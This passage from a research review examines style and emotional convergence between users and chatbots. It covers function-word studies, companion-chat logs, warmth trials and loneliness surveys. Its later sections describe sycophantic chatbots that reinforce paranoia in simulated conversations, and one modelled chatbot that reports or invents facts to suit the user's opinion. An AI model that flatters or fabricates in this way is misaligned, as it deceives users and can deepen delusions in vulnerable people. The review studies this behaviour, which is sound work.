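The high figure for the first reply may partly come from which strangers' messages were used. Chen and colleagues compared the first reply with its user's opening message and with strangers' messages from any point in a conversation. An opening message is often a complete request, perhaps with a long passage pasted in, while a later one may be only "make it shorter". Rates of function words in such a short message are erratic, so it tends to resemble other texts less. If openings are longer than later messages, the first reply would look specially adapted to its user even if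 it weren't. Comparing it only with other people's opening messages would remove this problem.

The growth on the users' side is small. At 0.004 per turn, it adds up to about 0.034 over nine turns, while message scores within a conversation typically vary by about 0.3. Similarity rose over time in only 50.2% of conversations, but the average went up because the rises were larger than the falls.

Chen and colleagues analysed the ten categories of function word separately and found that users moved reliably closer to the chatbot in only two: second-person pronouns such as "you" and first-person singular pronouns such as "I". Over nine turns, users' rate of "you" words moved about 0.7 percentage points closer to the chatbot's, relative to strangers. At the median message length of 18 words, that is roughly one "you" in every eight messages. The change for "I" words was about 0.6 points.

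The fall in "I" may only reflect how people warm up in conversation generally. Its rate fell by 0.10 percentage points per turn in Chen and colleagues' 500 telephone calls between strangers, compared with 0.06 among GPT-4o's users. The change in "you" is therefore more likely to reflect adaptation.

People on the telephone were less similar to their partners than to strangers, by 0.031, and similarity rose over time in only 43.6% of calls. Chen and colleagues suggest that speakers take on complementary roles, such as telling a story and listening to it. A listener who says "uh-huh" matches the storyteller's style badly but is still doing what the storyteller wants, so high similarity is not a reliable sign of good conversation. Since these were spoken conversations with a median turn of 11 words, comparing them with written chats can't show that having a chatbot as a partner makes users converge.

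Growth also seems to depend on the subject of the conversation. Chen and colleagues sorted conversations by keywords in the opening message. In conversations about coding, creative writing, factual questions or advice, users showed no significant growth. All the clear growth came from the 626 conversations that matched none of the keywords, where it was 0.008 per turn. Chen and colleagues think that a task like coding leaves users less freedom in how they present themselves. This is plausible, but the unmatched conversations include translation, brainstorming, casual chat and role-play. In role-play, a scene can move from narration to dialogue and change both sides' pronouns at once. The analysis would need to separate these uses before it could show that free conversation brings users closer to the chatbot.

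### Why the two studies disagree about trend

In English, both studies found no change over time in how far the chatbot adapts its function words, once its first reply is excluded. They disagree about the users. Blevins found a slope of −0.0003 per turn in users' function-word coordination, which is indistinguishable from zero, while Chen and colleagues found growth of 0.004 in users' similarity to the chatbot.

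These numbers measure different things. If a user starts writing "you" more often in every message, the coordination score stays the same, even though the user's style moves closer to that of a chatbot that uses "you" often.

The studies also differ in how easily they could detect a change in only "I" and "you". Chen and colleagues used rates and tested the two separately. For her test of trends, Blevins averaged nine categories, one of which grouped "I", "you" and "they" together as personal pronouns. She also recorded only whether a message contained a category, so one "you" counted the same as five. Her average could easily miss a small shift in "I" or "you".

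The two samples barely overlap in length. Blevins excluded conversations with more than 10 turn pairs. Chen and colleagues required only five pairs, but 1,313 of their 1,319 conversations reached a tenth user message, and most had at least eleven pairs. People who have longer conversations may behave differently from the start. In Blevins's sample, the shorter conversations end before the later turns, so her averages for those turns describe a smaller and different group of people.

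The difference in models is a less likely explanation. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on 499 conversations with GPT-3.5, one of the models in Blevins's data, and again estimated growth of 0.004 per turn. With fewer conversations, the result was not significant (p = 0.109), but the matching estimates give no sign that GPT-4o's users behaved differently.

The disagreement may also arise partly because the growth estimate is fragile. When Chen and colleagues left out the first position, the estimate fell from 0.004 to 0.002 and was no longer significant (p = 0.19). They attribute this to reduced statistical power, but leaving out the last position also removes data, and the estimate stayed at 0.004. Much of the growth therefore seems to happen between the user's second and third messages, which looks more like an early adjustment than a steady drift.

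Both studies can be right, because users may respond to each message about as strongly at the tenth turn as at the second while their pronouns shift slightly early on. The evidence for the steady response is stronger because it recurs across languages, while the shift depends on which turns the analysis includes. Researchers could test whether both patterns occur together by calculating both measures for the same conversations, with "I" and "you" as separate categories.

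### Sentence structure

*Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested for a trend, in this case in how complicated each side's sentences were. It used four measures, including how deeply phrases sit inside other phrases and how far apart grammatically related words are. "There are three rounds" scores low on all four, while a sentence with several embedded clauses scores higher. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 models from a public demonstration site.

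Wang and colleagues selected 7,850 English and 234 German conversations with at least eight turns on each side, and divided each into eight phases. They counted a conversation as converging if the gap between the two sides was smaller in the last phase than in the first and had shrunk at least twice along the way. They then shuffled the turns within each conversation and counted again to see how often convergence would happen by chance.

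On a combined measure of complexity, 41.2% of the English conversations converged, against 47.3% after shuffling. Convergence was also less common in the real order than in the shuffled one on the other three measures. Wang and colleagues report this as an absence of convergence, but the results suggest that the two sides' sentences were more likely to become less alike than chance would predict.

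Conversations between people can show the same pattern. In 1,855 everyday English conversations, 38.7% converged on the combined measure, compared with 48.2% after shuffling. Convergence was clearest in 50 conversations in which one German speaker explained a board game to another, where 76.0% converged, compared with 47.8% after shuffling. The explainers gradually simplified their sentences. The purpose of a conversation may therefore affect convergence more than whether one of the speakers is a machine.

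Wang and colleagues did find convergence when they compared all four measures together. The distance between users and chatbots fell steadily over the eight phases in both English and German. This method can count different features as a match, such as longer grammatical links on one side and deeper nesting on the other.

This result needs more checking. As published, the formula gives a distance of zero whenever a phase contains only one turn from each side, however different the two turns are. Conversations with just over eight turns per side will have many such phases. If these phases are more common near the end, the distance will shrink even if neither side adapts. When Wang and colleagues excluded shorter conversations, the trend disappeared in German, which would fit this explanation, but they report no such loss in English. They also didn't compare this trend with shuffled conversations,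 although they did so for the separate measures.

### Direction and culture

In *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, Chang and Wang studied whether adaptation varies with users' national culture. They used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The conversations are very short, with about 3.4 turn pairs each.

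Chang and Wang calculated style matching scores for more than 100 word categories, including many that depend on topic. They report that 58 of the 98 categories with significant results converged over time. However, they counted a category as converging if its score rose faster than the average for all categories. By this definition, a category could count as converging even if every score fell, as long as its own fell less than average. About half of a set of numbers will normally be above their average, so a count of 58 out of 98 can't show that users and models grew more alike.

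The study's evidence on the direction of influence is more useful. It comes from Granger causality tests, which check whether one party's earlier messages improve predictions of the other's next message beyond what the other's own earlier messages allow. The researchers grouped users by their countries' scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Depending on the group, users' word use helped to predict the model's in 47% to 81% of categories, and the model's helped to predict the users' in 18% to 46%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Influence therefore seems to run in both directions, but more often from user to model.

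The test may even understate this asymmetry because it used a lag of one step. If Chang and Wang numbered each user message together with its reply, as they did for the matching scores, one step back from a user's message is the reply the user has just read. One step back from the model's reply is the user message before the one it answers. The test would then include the user's immediate response to the model but miss the model's immediate response to the user.

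The cultural differences are less certain. For example, models adapted in 81% of categories to users from countries that score high on "indulgence", and in 52% to users from countries that score low. But tests are more likely to reach significance with more data, so groups with more participants will show "adaptation" in more categories even if models adapt equally to every group. Conversations of three or four turn pairs are also far too short to test individually, so the results depend on how the researchers combined them.

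### Same subject, different style

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that users and chatbots converged in meaning in about 77% of conversations but diverged in language in about 57%. It describes accommodation as asymmetric and "AI-led", which presumably means that the chatbots adapted more than the users did.

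If neither side adapted, random variation would still make about half of all conversations look convergent. The 57% is close to that, and the 77% is well above it. But the abstract gives no shuffled baseline, and a conversation that narrows from gardening in general to one tomato plant will converge in meaning even if neither side adapts.

At most 43% of these conversations converged in style, which is roughly in line with 50.2% of the GPT-4o conversations and 43.6% of the telephone calls that Chen and colleagues studied. The measures differ, so the exact percentages aren't comparable, but none of them is evidence that conversations usually converge in style.

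A graduate student learning English asked ChatGPT about academic writing each week for seven weeks, and the record shows the same split in more detail. Massaro and Beccia summarise three analyses of it in *Co-Adaptation in Human–Machine Interaction*. The student and ChatGPT both began formally and politely. Over the weeks, the student's messages became shorter and more casual, with less careful punctuation and no closing remarks, while ChatGPT kept writing polished, instructive paragraphs. They stayed on the same subjects throughout.

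ChatGPT also changed its position while keeping its style. In the fifth week, the student repeatedly disputed its account of the three "moves" in a scientific introduction, until it gave the version taught in the course. A measure of style alone would have shown the two diverging that week, even though ChatGPT had adopted the student's view. The correction was reasonable here, but a chatbot could also yield to a mistaken user, and a measure of style would not detect that either.

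Adaptation is also hard to recognise by reading conversations. *Co-Adaptation in Learner–ChatGPT Dyadic Interaction*, by Beccia, Park and Williams, traced words and sentence patterns from one side to the other. ChatGPT opened each session with "Can you please tell me…", and in the second week the student replied with "Can you help to spot…". The student might have picked up the pattern, but this is also a very common way to ask for help. When the student asked "Is it important to…?", ChatGPT answered "Yes, it is important to…", which English grammar makes the natural answer even without adaptation.

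The phrase "scientific writing" is a clearer warning that a shared phrase can recur without either party having taken it from the other. The student introduced it in the first week, and ChatGPT used it in weeks three, four and five, when the student did not. ChatGPT carried nothing over from one week to the next, so it must have got the phrase from the subject, its instructions or its usual wording. Beccia and colleagues treat this as the student failing to reciprocate, but it is weaker evidence for that.

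The lack of memory also limits what the case can show about current use. A chatbot that saved notes about its user might have kept some of the student's words or become more casual too.

### Habits across many conversations

A user's style could change between conversations even if it hardly changes within one. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users through 139,535 conversations in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*. They looked only at the opening messages and separated each request from the words around it, such as "can you" or "I need".

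Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five conversations and rarely added new ones, although they kept bringing new tasks. Users who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. These users may already have been polite, so the difference doesn't show that the early conversations formed the habit.

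The result is only indirect evidence about a change that Chen and colleagues' method cannot detect, a slow shift towards the chatbot's general way of writing. If regular users were all shifting towards one style, their messages should also become more alike. Zhu and colleagues found that different users' phrasing stayed as far apart as it had been at the start, even while each user became more consistent. However, they didn't measure similarity to the chatbot, and they examined only the opening message of each chat. A user could begin every chat in the same way and still pick up the chatbot's phrases later on.

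Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found similar stability among 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Sentence length, which they used as a measure of complexity, rose 6% to 10% for individual users. The change across all users was about three times larger, mainly because people who joined later wrote differently from earlier users. A researcher who compared January's messages with June's without tracking individuals could easily mistake the arrival of new users for the chatbot's influence.

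These averages could also hide changes in opposite directions. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that users may change in different ways. If a few people's style became much more like a chatbot's while other people's became less like it, an average over thousands of users would barely change.

### Beyond the tenth turn

Blevins's conversations end at ten turn pairs by design. Chen and colleagues' conversations average 36.7 messages, or about 18 pairs, but the analysis covers only the first ten positions, partly because fewer conversations continue beyond that. Wang and colleagues included longer conversations, but they divided each one into eight phases, so the end of a short chat and the end of a long one fall in the same category. None of these analyses can show what happens at the hundredth turn.

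These studies also describe older models. Blevins's data come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues' main sample comes from versions of GPT-4o released in 2024. Newer chatbots may lead their users more. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of the chatbot's suggestions for what to do next rose from about 11% to almost 50%, most noticeably after the release of GPT-4o. This finding concerns the direction of conversations rather than their style, but when users follow more suggestions, the chatbot sets more of the conversation.

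Some evidence from other companies' chatbots comes from *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations that users had made public. On all five services covered, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. The researchers averaged each side's toxicity over the whole conversation, so the correlations don't show which side became toxic first or whether the toxicity grew. Some of the correlation may also come from chatbots doing what users asked, such as writing an insulting poem.

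Longer records do exist, even within WildChat, where Karnam and colleagues count 837 users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. But WildChat identifies people by scrambled internet addresses, so it may combine two people who share a connection or count one person twice after a change of network. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat over-represents experienced users and contains many automated prompts, such as thousands of translation requests that follow one template. An analysis of long histories would have to remove the automated prompts, because a program that reuses a template would appear to have a perfectly stable style.

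Donated histories identify users more reliably, but they are harder to share. Karnam and colleagues' participants obtained their records under European data protection law and consented to the research. The researchers don't share the data and plan to delete them within three years of finishing the project. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 Americans who opted in for payment, with more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) combines 553 donated transcripts from the companion services Replika and Character.AI with 386 from a four-week study in which 110 people talked each week with a version of GPT-4.1 that remembered earlier sessions. The four-week study would suit a comparison with the student whose chatbot remembered nothing.

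Privacy protection can also make a collection useless for studying style. *RealCompanion* (2026) follows users of a companion app for between 36 and 120 days, much longer than most public datasets do. Every turn was paraphrased before release. Researchers could still study topics or opinions, but any pattern in the function words might come from the paraphrasing.

The table compares the main collections. Lengths are average turn pairs per conversation, except for RealCompanion.

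| Collection | Length | Following one user over time | Models | Source and consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | 1.7 | Imprecise; about 95% of users have only one conversation | OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Public; users agreed to share chats in return for free access |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.0 | Not reliable | 25 models | Public; chats from visitors to a demonstration site |
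| PRISM | 3.4 | Possible, with about five conversations per person | Several, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Public; study participants who also gave personal details |
| ShareChat | 4.6 | Not possible for most services | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity | Public; users had published links to their chats |
| InVivoGPT (Karnam and colleagues) | 6.0 | Possible, over an average of 714 days | ChatGPT models from 2022 to 2026 | Private; donors gave explicit consent |
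| RealCompanion | 36 to 120 days per user | Possible | One companion app | Released with every turn reworded; taken from the app's own records |

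## Emotional mirroring in trials and in logs of companion use

Most everyday chats are about tasks, so they show little of how emotion passes between a user and a chatbot. People write with more feeling when they use companion services such as Replika and Character.AI, or when they bring personal troubles to a general chatbot. Researchers have scored the emotion in these messages and have also asked users how they feel. The two measures can disagree, since a person who types "lol I'm fine" may be miserable, and a user playing a villain may write furious lines while having a good time. A chatbot can also write a sad sentence without being sad. A study of the sentiment in messages is therefore only indirect evidence about the writer's mood, and a study of mood is only indirect evidence about sentiment.

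### Scoring emotion and testing who leads

To score the valence of a message, researchers count its positive and negative words, run a classifier trained on labelled comments, or put a question about the message to a language model. They can then test whether the chatbot's reply helps to predict the user's next message:

user's next score = a + b × user's last score + c × chatbot's reply

Here b measures how much the user's own mood carries over, and c measures how much the chatbot's reply adds. This applies the Granger test to valence. Researchers swap the user and the chatbot to test influence in the other direction.

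The invented scores below, on a scale from −5 to 5, show why the user's last message has to be in the equation.

| User's last message | Chatbot's reply | User's next message, if the reply has influence | User's next message, if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| −4 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In the last column, users drift halfway back to neutral, whatever the chatbot writes. Yet their next message averages −2 after a reply of −4, 0 after a neutral reply and 2 after a reply of 4. A researcher who compared only the replies and the next messages would conclude that each point of valence in the reply moves the user by half a point. The researcher can avoid this mistake by comparing users who started from the same score. If replies influence users, a user at −4 goes to −3 after a gloomy reply and to −1 after a neutral one, whereas without influence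 the user goes to −2 after either reply.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) warns that Granger causality tests can still mislead when a cause goes unrecorded. Suppose a user writes "He's home early again", which a classifier scores as neutral. The chatbot replies with concern, and the user then describes a frightening marriage. The reply predicts the user's next message very well, but only because the chatbot detected dread that the classifier missed.

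### Matching, soothing and escalating

A strong correlation between the user's valence and the chatbot's doesn't show whether the chatbot is helping. Suppose a user sends four messages with valence scores of −1, −2, −3 and −2.

| Chatbot | Scores of its replies | Correlation with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's sadness | −1, −2, −3, −2 | 1 |
| Soothes it | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 |
| Escalates it | −2, −3, −4, −3 | 1 |

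The slope is also 1 in every row. Only the average level differs, and it can mislead too. "That sounds unbearable, I'm so sorry" scores as sad but may comfort the user, while "Cheer up, it's not so bad!" scores as happy but may hurt. To tell whether a reply comforted or hurt the user, a researcher has to look at what the user writes next.

*Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) studied Comment Robert, a chatbot that replies to posts on the Chinese social network Weibo, and traced sentiment from the user's post to the chatbot's reply to the user's follow-up. Many gloomy users became more positive after an uplifting reply. Some cheerful users became more cheerful, while others turned angry or frustrated, even after replies that seemed supportive. The study didn't compare these users with users who got no reply, so some of the gloomy ones might have become more positive anyway.

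### Contagion through text alone

Theories of emotional contagion based on faces and voices leave it unclear whether writing can pass on a mood. The best-known test, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), changed how many emotional posts by friends appeared in the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive and more negative posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite.

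The effects were tiny, at most about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. They were also measured from what people wrote, which may not reflect how they felt. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy might hold back good news out of tact, without feeling any worse.

The experiment drew strong objections because Facebook's users did not know they were in it. The journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out. An experiment on unsuspecting chatbot users would be the most realistic test of emotional influence, but few would now defend it, so researchers mostly either observe real users or experiment on volunteers.

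Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain to detect emotional influence without manipulating anyone. Rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and also that of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. For each person the rain affected directly, it altered the emotional expression of about one to two others. The same method could detect a user's influence on a chatbot. Rain doesn't affect a chatbot directly, so if its replies turn gloomier on wet days, the change must have come through the user's messages. To test the chatbot's influence on the user, researchers need something that changes only the chatbot.

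### Chats that companion users shared

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) scored both sides of more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots, which users had posted as screenshots on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The average screenshot showed 5.5 turns. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 on each of eight emotions, and the researchers used the user's score to predict the score of the chatbot's reply.

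The slope was positive for every emotion. It was highest for joy (0.333) and love (0.308), lower for sadness (0.166) and anger (0.113), and lowest for surprise (0.068). Averaged over whole conversations, chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than users, and more joy, optimism and sadness.

The evidence from Chu and colleagues doesn't support their further claim that the chatbots amplify emotion. They found that after a user's first strongly emotional message, the reply scored higher on that emotion than chatbots' messages usually did. But that would also be true of a chatbot that answered fury with mild irritation. With a slope of 0.113, a message that is 0.5 points angrier gets a reply only about 0.06 points angrier, which looks more like damping. Classifier errors pull such slopes towards zero, so the real response may be stronger.

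The evidence on which side led is weak. The regression leaves out the chatbot's own previous message, and Chu and colleagues did not run the reverse regression, predicting the user's emotion from the chatbot's. They checked which side first passed a score of 0.5, and users came first for seven of the eight emotions. However, screenshots seldom show the start of a conversation, so a user who seems to lead may be responding to an earlier message that isn't shown.

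Chu and colleagues also conclude that users start most of the harmful exchanges. That is true of the top message in the screenshots, but over the first four messages it clearly holds only for self-harm, which users introduced 164 times and chatbots 70 times. Users introduced harassment 1,947 times and chatbots 2,339 times, roughly in proportion to how many messages each side wrote. As they acknowledge, people also tend to post the funny or shocking parts of their chats, so none of these rates describes companion use in general.

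*Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen, 2025) avoided that kind of selection by recording everything visitors wrote at a storytelling installation in a science museum. Over nine days, visitors took 3,230 turns with a language model, producing 27 stories. The valence of the model's text followed that of the visitors' text, with no significant effect in the other direction (p = 0.93). In the co-writing experiment by Fundal and Bizzoni, people did follow the model, though less than half as strongly as it followed them.

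When Fundal and colleagues replaced the visitors with a second language model, each side followed the other. A simulation that uses a language model to play the user may therefore show a mutual loop that would be nearly absent with real people.

They also report a "rubber-band effect". When the gap in valence between a visitor and the model widened from the early to the middle part of a session, it tended to shrink again by the end. The slope relating the second change to the first was −0.68. If the gaps varied purely at random, regression to the mean alone would give a slope of about −0.5, and the slope for the two language models was −0.45. The visitors' data are therefore at most weak evidence of a pull back towards the starting point.

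### How users' tone changes during a chat

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*. It examined "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges that people begin for emotional or psychological reasons, such as coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play. These made up 2.9% of a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations. Users' messages in them typically became more positive as the conversation went on.

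If Claude usually deepened people's distress, average sentiment should have fallen. Downward spirals within a single chat are therefore unlikely to be typical, although an average can hide rare ones. Many of these users may well have felt better for talking, but sentiment could also have risen because people who arrive upset tend to calm down with time, and many sign off with thanks whether or not they feel better. The analysis tracked only the users' sentiment, so it can't show whether Claude's tone contributed to the change.

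Valence is also poor at detecting the opposite problem, because a user who grows more and more elated about a worthless invention would be scored as improving. A conversation can also change character while its tone stays pleasant. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's observation that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turn into companionship.

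### Emotional language among heavy users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the emotional language of both users and the chatbot. They analysed more than three million real conversations and ran a four-week trial. For each conversation, a language model answered twelve questions about the user's messages, such as whether the user was seeking support, and six about the chatbot's, such as whether it had used a pet name.

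Phang and colleagues used platform logs to follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. For most emotional cues, most users almost never triggered the classifier, while a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the rates mostly stayed flat or fell, but they rose for a small group. These users and the chatbot might have been reinforcing each other's emotional expression, or the users might have been responding to something else in their lives, such as a divorce. Phang and colleagues say the logs can't show whether the chatbot pushes people towards emotional use or serves a desire they already had.

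The trial shows how much self-selection can distort such logs. On the platform, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, these cues were more common in text. People who want an emotional conversation seem to choose voice, which probably doesn't itself make people emotional.

### Giving people warmer or colder chatbots

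*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. They talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, using text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Some discussed personal topics, some discussed impersonal ones, and the rest chose their own.

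Comparing the two voices directly tests whether the chatbot can lead users' emotional language. The chatbot gave more emotional cues when it used the engaging voice, but users did not clearly give more in return. They told the engaging voice more facts and thoughts about themselves, but expressed their feelings about equally to both. So a warmer chatbot did not reliably draw out warmer language, which agrees with the museum stories. This comparison is a better test because people were randomly assigned to their chatbot.

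In text chats, the chatbot and its users disclosed personal matters at similar average levels. Fang and colleagues suggest that this reflects more mirroring, but the averages could match even if the chatbot didn't adjust to individual users.

At the end of the trial, people who felt that the chatbot shared their emotions reported more emotional dependence on it, while people who felt that it recognised and cared about their distress reported more contact with other people. These correlations are exploratory, and the dependence and contact may have led to the perceptions. They still suggest that asking users whether a chatbot "responds to their feelings" would combine two quite different experiences, matching and soothing.

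In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They made the versions by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity, a change that users can't override by asking for a different tone. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated their mood just before and after each chat.

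Kirk and colleagues set a chatbot's warmth at random. After talking to a warm version, people felt about 2.5 points better, on a 100-point scale, than people who had talked to a cold one. Because the warmth was randomized, the chatbot must have caused the difference. This is the clearest evidence that a chatbot's manner can change how its user feels, though the effect is small and could just as easily come from enjoying the chat as from picking up the chatbot's emotional tone. The trial did not test how far the chatbot's tone followed the user's.

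The effect also faded. Mood after talking to the warm versions fell by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points over the 20 sessions, with no significant fall for the cold versions. The warm versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank too, from 11 points to 4. If emotional influence always wore off like this, a mutual loop would tend to weaken by itself.

Attachment, by contrast, grew: participants became sadder each week about their conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, even as they felt less understood. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the study's ending. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person falls into this group for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one.

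Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version with the greatest effect.

After four weeks, warmth had made no measurable difference to participants' emotional health or social lives. Those assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

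### Comfort now and loneliness later

Lonely people often find companion chatbots comforting. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, apparently because users felt heard. That is a real benefit, particularly for people with nobody to call at night.

It is less clear that repeated chats with an AI reduce loneliness over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted another student chosen at random, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, told 404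 Media that people do feel better right after talking to an AI, so the two results may differ mainly because the researchers asked at different times.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups' social health did not differ significantly. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, but the measure did not distinguish good effects from bad ones.

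In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants on average became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could be due to the season. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after adjustment for their starting levels. However, participants chose how much extra time to spend, and those who already socialised less tended to spend more.

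Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year to find out which comes first, loneliness or social use of chatbots. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Folk told 404 Media that the results suggest a negative feedback loop, but cautioned against calling it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could drive both. The case for a loop also depends on the single question, because the broader measure only supports the link from disconnection to later chatbot use.

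For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of them had stopped using it. How heavily people used it at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. People who used it heavily at the time of the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

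Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same second survey, so the order could be reversed. Someone who loses touch with friends may feel worse and turn to a chatbot. The links were also weak. The indirect link from chatbot use to well-being, through lost company, was about 0.02 standard deviations.

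None of these trials and surveys of loneliness tested whether users whose chatbots mirrored their emotions more closely became lonelier or more dependent than others. Researchers could test this by scoring the emotion in both sides of participants' conversations and surveying the same people every few weeks. They would need to analyse the heaviest users separately, in case only a few people are in a feedback loop with their chatbot.

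## Theories and simulations of a two-way loop

If a few heavy users are in a feedback loop with their chatbots, trials that measure only the user can't show what drives the loop or what would stop it. Researchers also can't rerun a logged conversation to see what would have happened after a different reply. Some have therefore turned to theory and to simulated conversations in which a program plays the user.

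### A delusion shared with a chatbot

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) proposes that something similar can happen between a user and a chatbot, and calls it "bidirectional belief amplification". Suppose a user suspects that their colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable, and the user takes this as outside confirmation and states the suspicion more firmly. That statement becomes part of the chatbot's context and makes its next reply even more accommodating.

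In this hypothesis, users contribute confirmation bias (giving more weight to information that fits what they already believe) and a readiness to treat fluent text as coming from someone who understands them. Chatbots contribute sycophancy and a tendency to take on whatever role the conversation suggests. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk because they tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. They also expect greater risk for people who have few others to talk to. Two members of the team who work in British mental health clinics report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

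To test the idea, they had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with a set level of paranoia and another play a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Every conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. They ran each pairing of user and chatbot ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

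Each side's paranoia predicted the paranoia in the other's next message, even after the analysis accounted for each side's own earlier paranoia. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. A one-unit rise in the user's paranoia therefore adds 0.450 to the chatbot's, which adds 0.450 × 0.374, or about 0.17, to the user's next message. Because this returned effect is smaller than the original rise, whether paranoia grows or fades depends on how much each side also carries over from its own earlier messages.

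The design also favoured a loop. The researchers told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, reasoning that a long conversation might lead a real chatbot to do the same. In those runs, the instructions supplied part of the chatbot's half of the loop. The simulated users are also a problem, because a language model may follow a chatbot more readily than a person would, as one did in the museum study by Fundal and colleagues. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. Their result is better evidence about the chatbot's half, since GPT-4o-mini's replies became more paranoid when its partner's messages did.

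### How a rational user can go wrong

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested whether a sycophantic chatbot could lead even a user without human biases into a false belief. They simulated the user with equations that update a belief by the rules of probability, rather than with a language model.

In their example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous or safe, and the truth is that they are safe. Each round starts with the user voicing an opinion, drawn at random from their current belief, so that a user who thinks danger 70% likely says "dangerous" 70% of the time. The chatbot looks at two facts, such as the day's headlines, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion that the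 user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. The user then updates:

new odds = old odds × P(report if vaccines are dangerous) / P(report if vaccines are safe)

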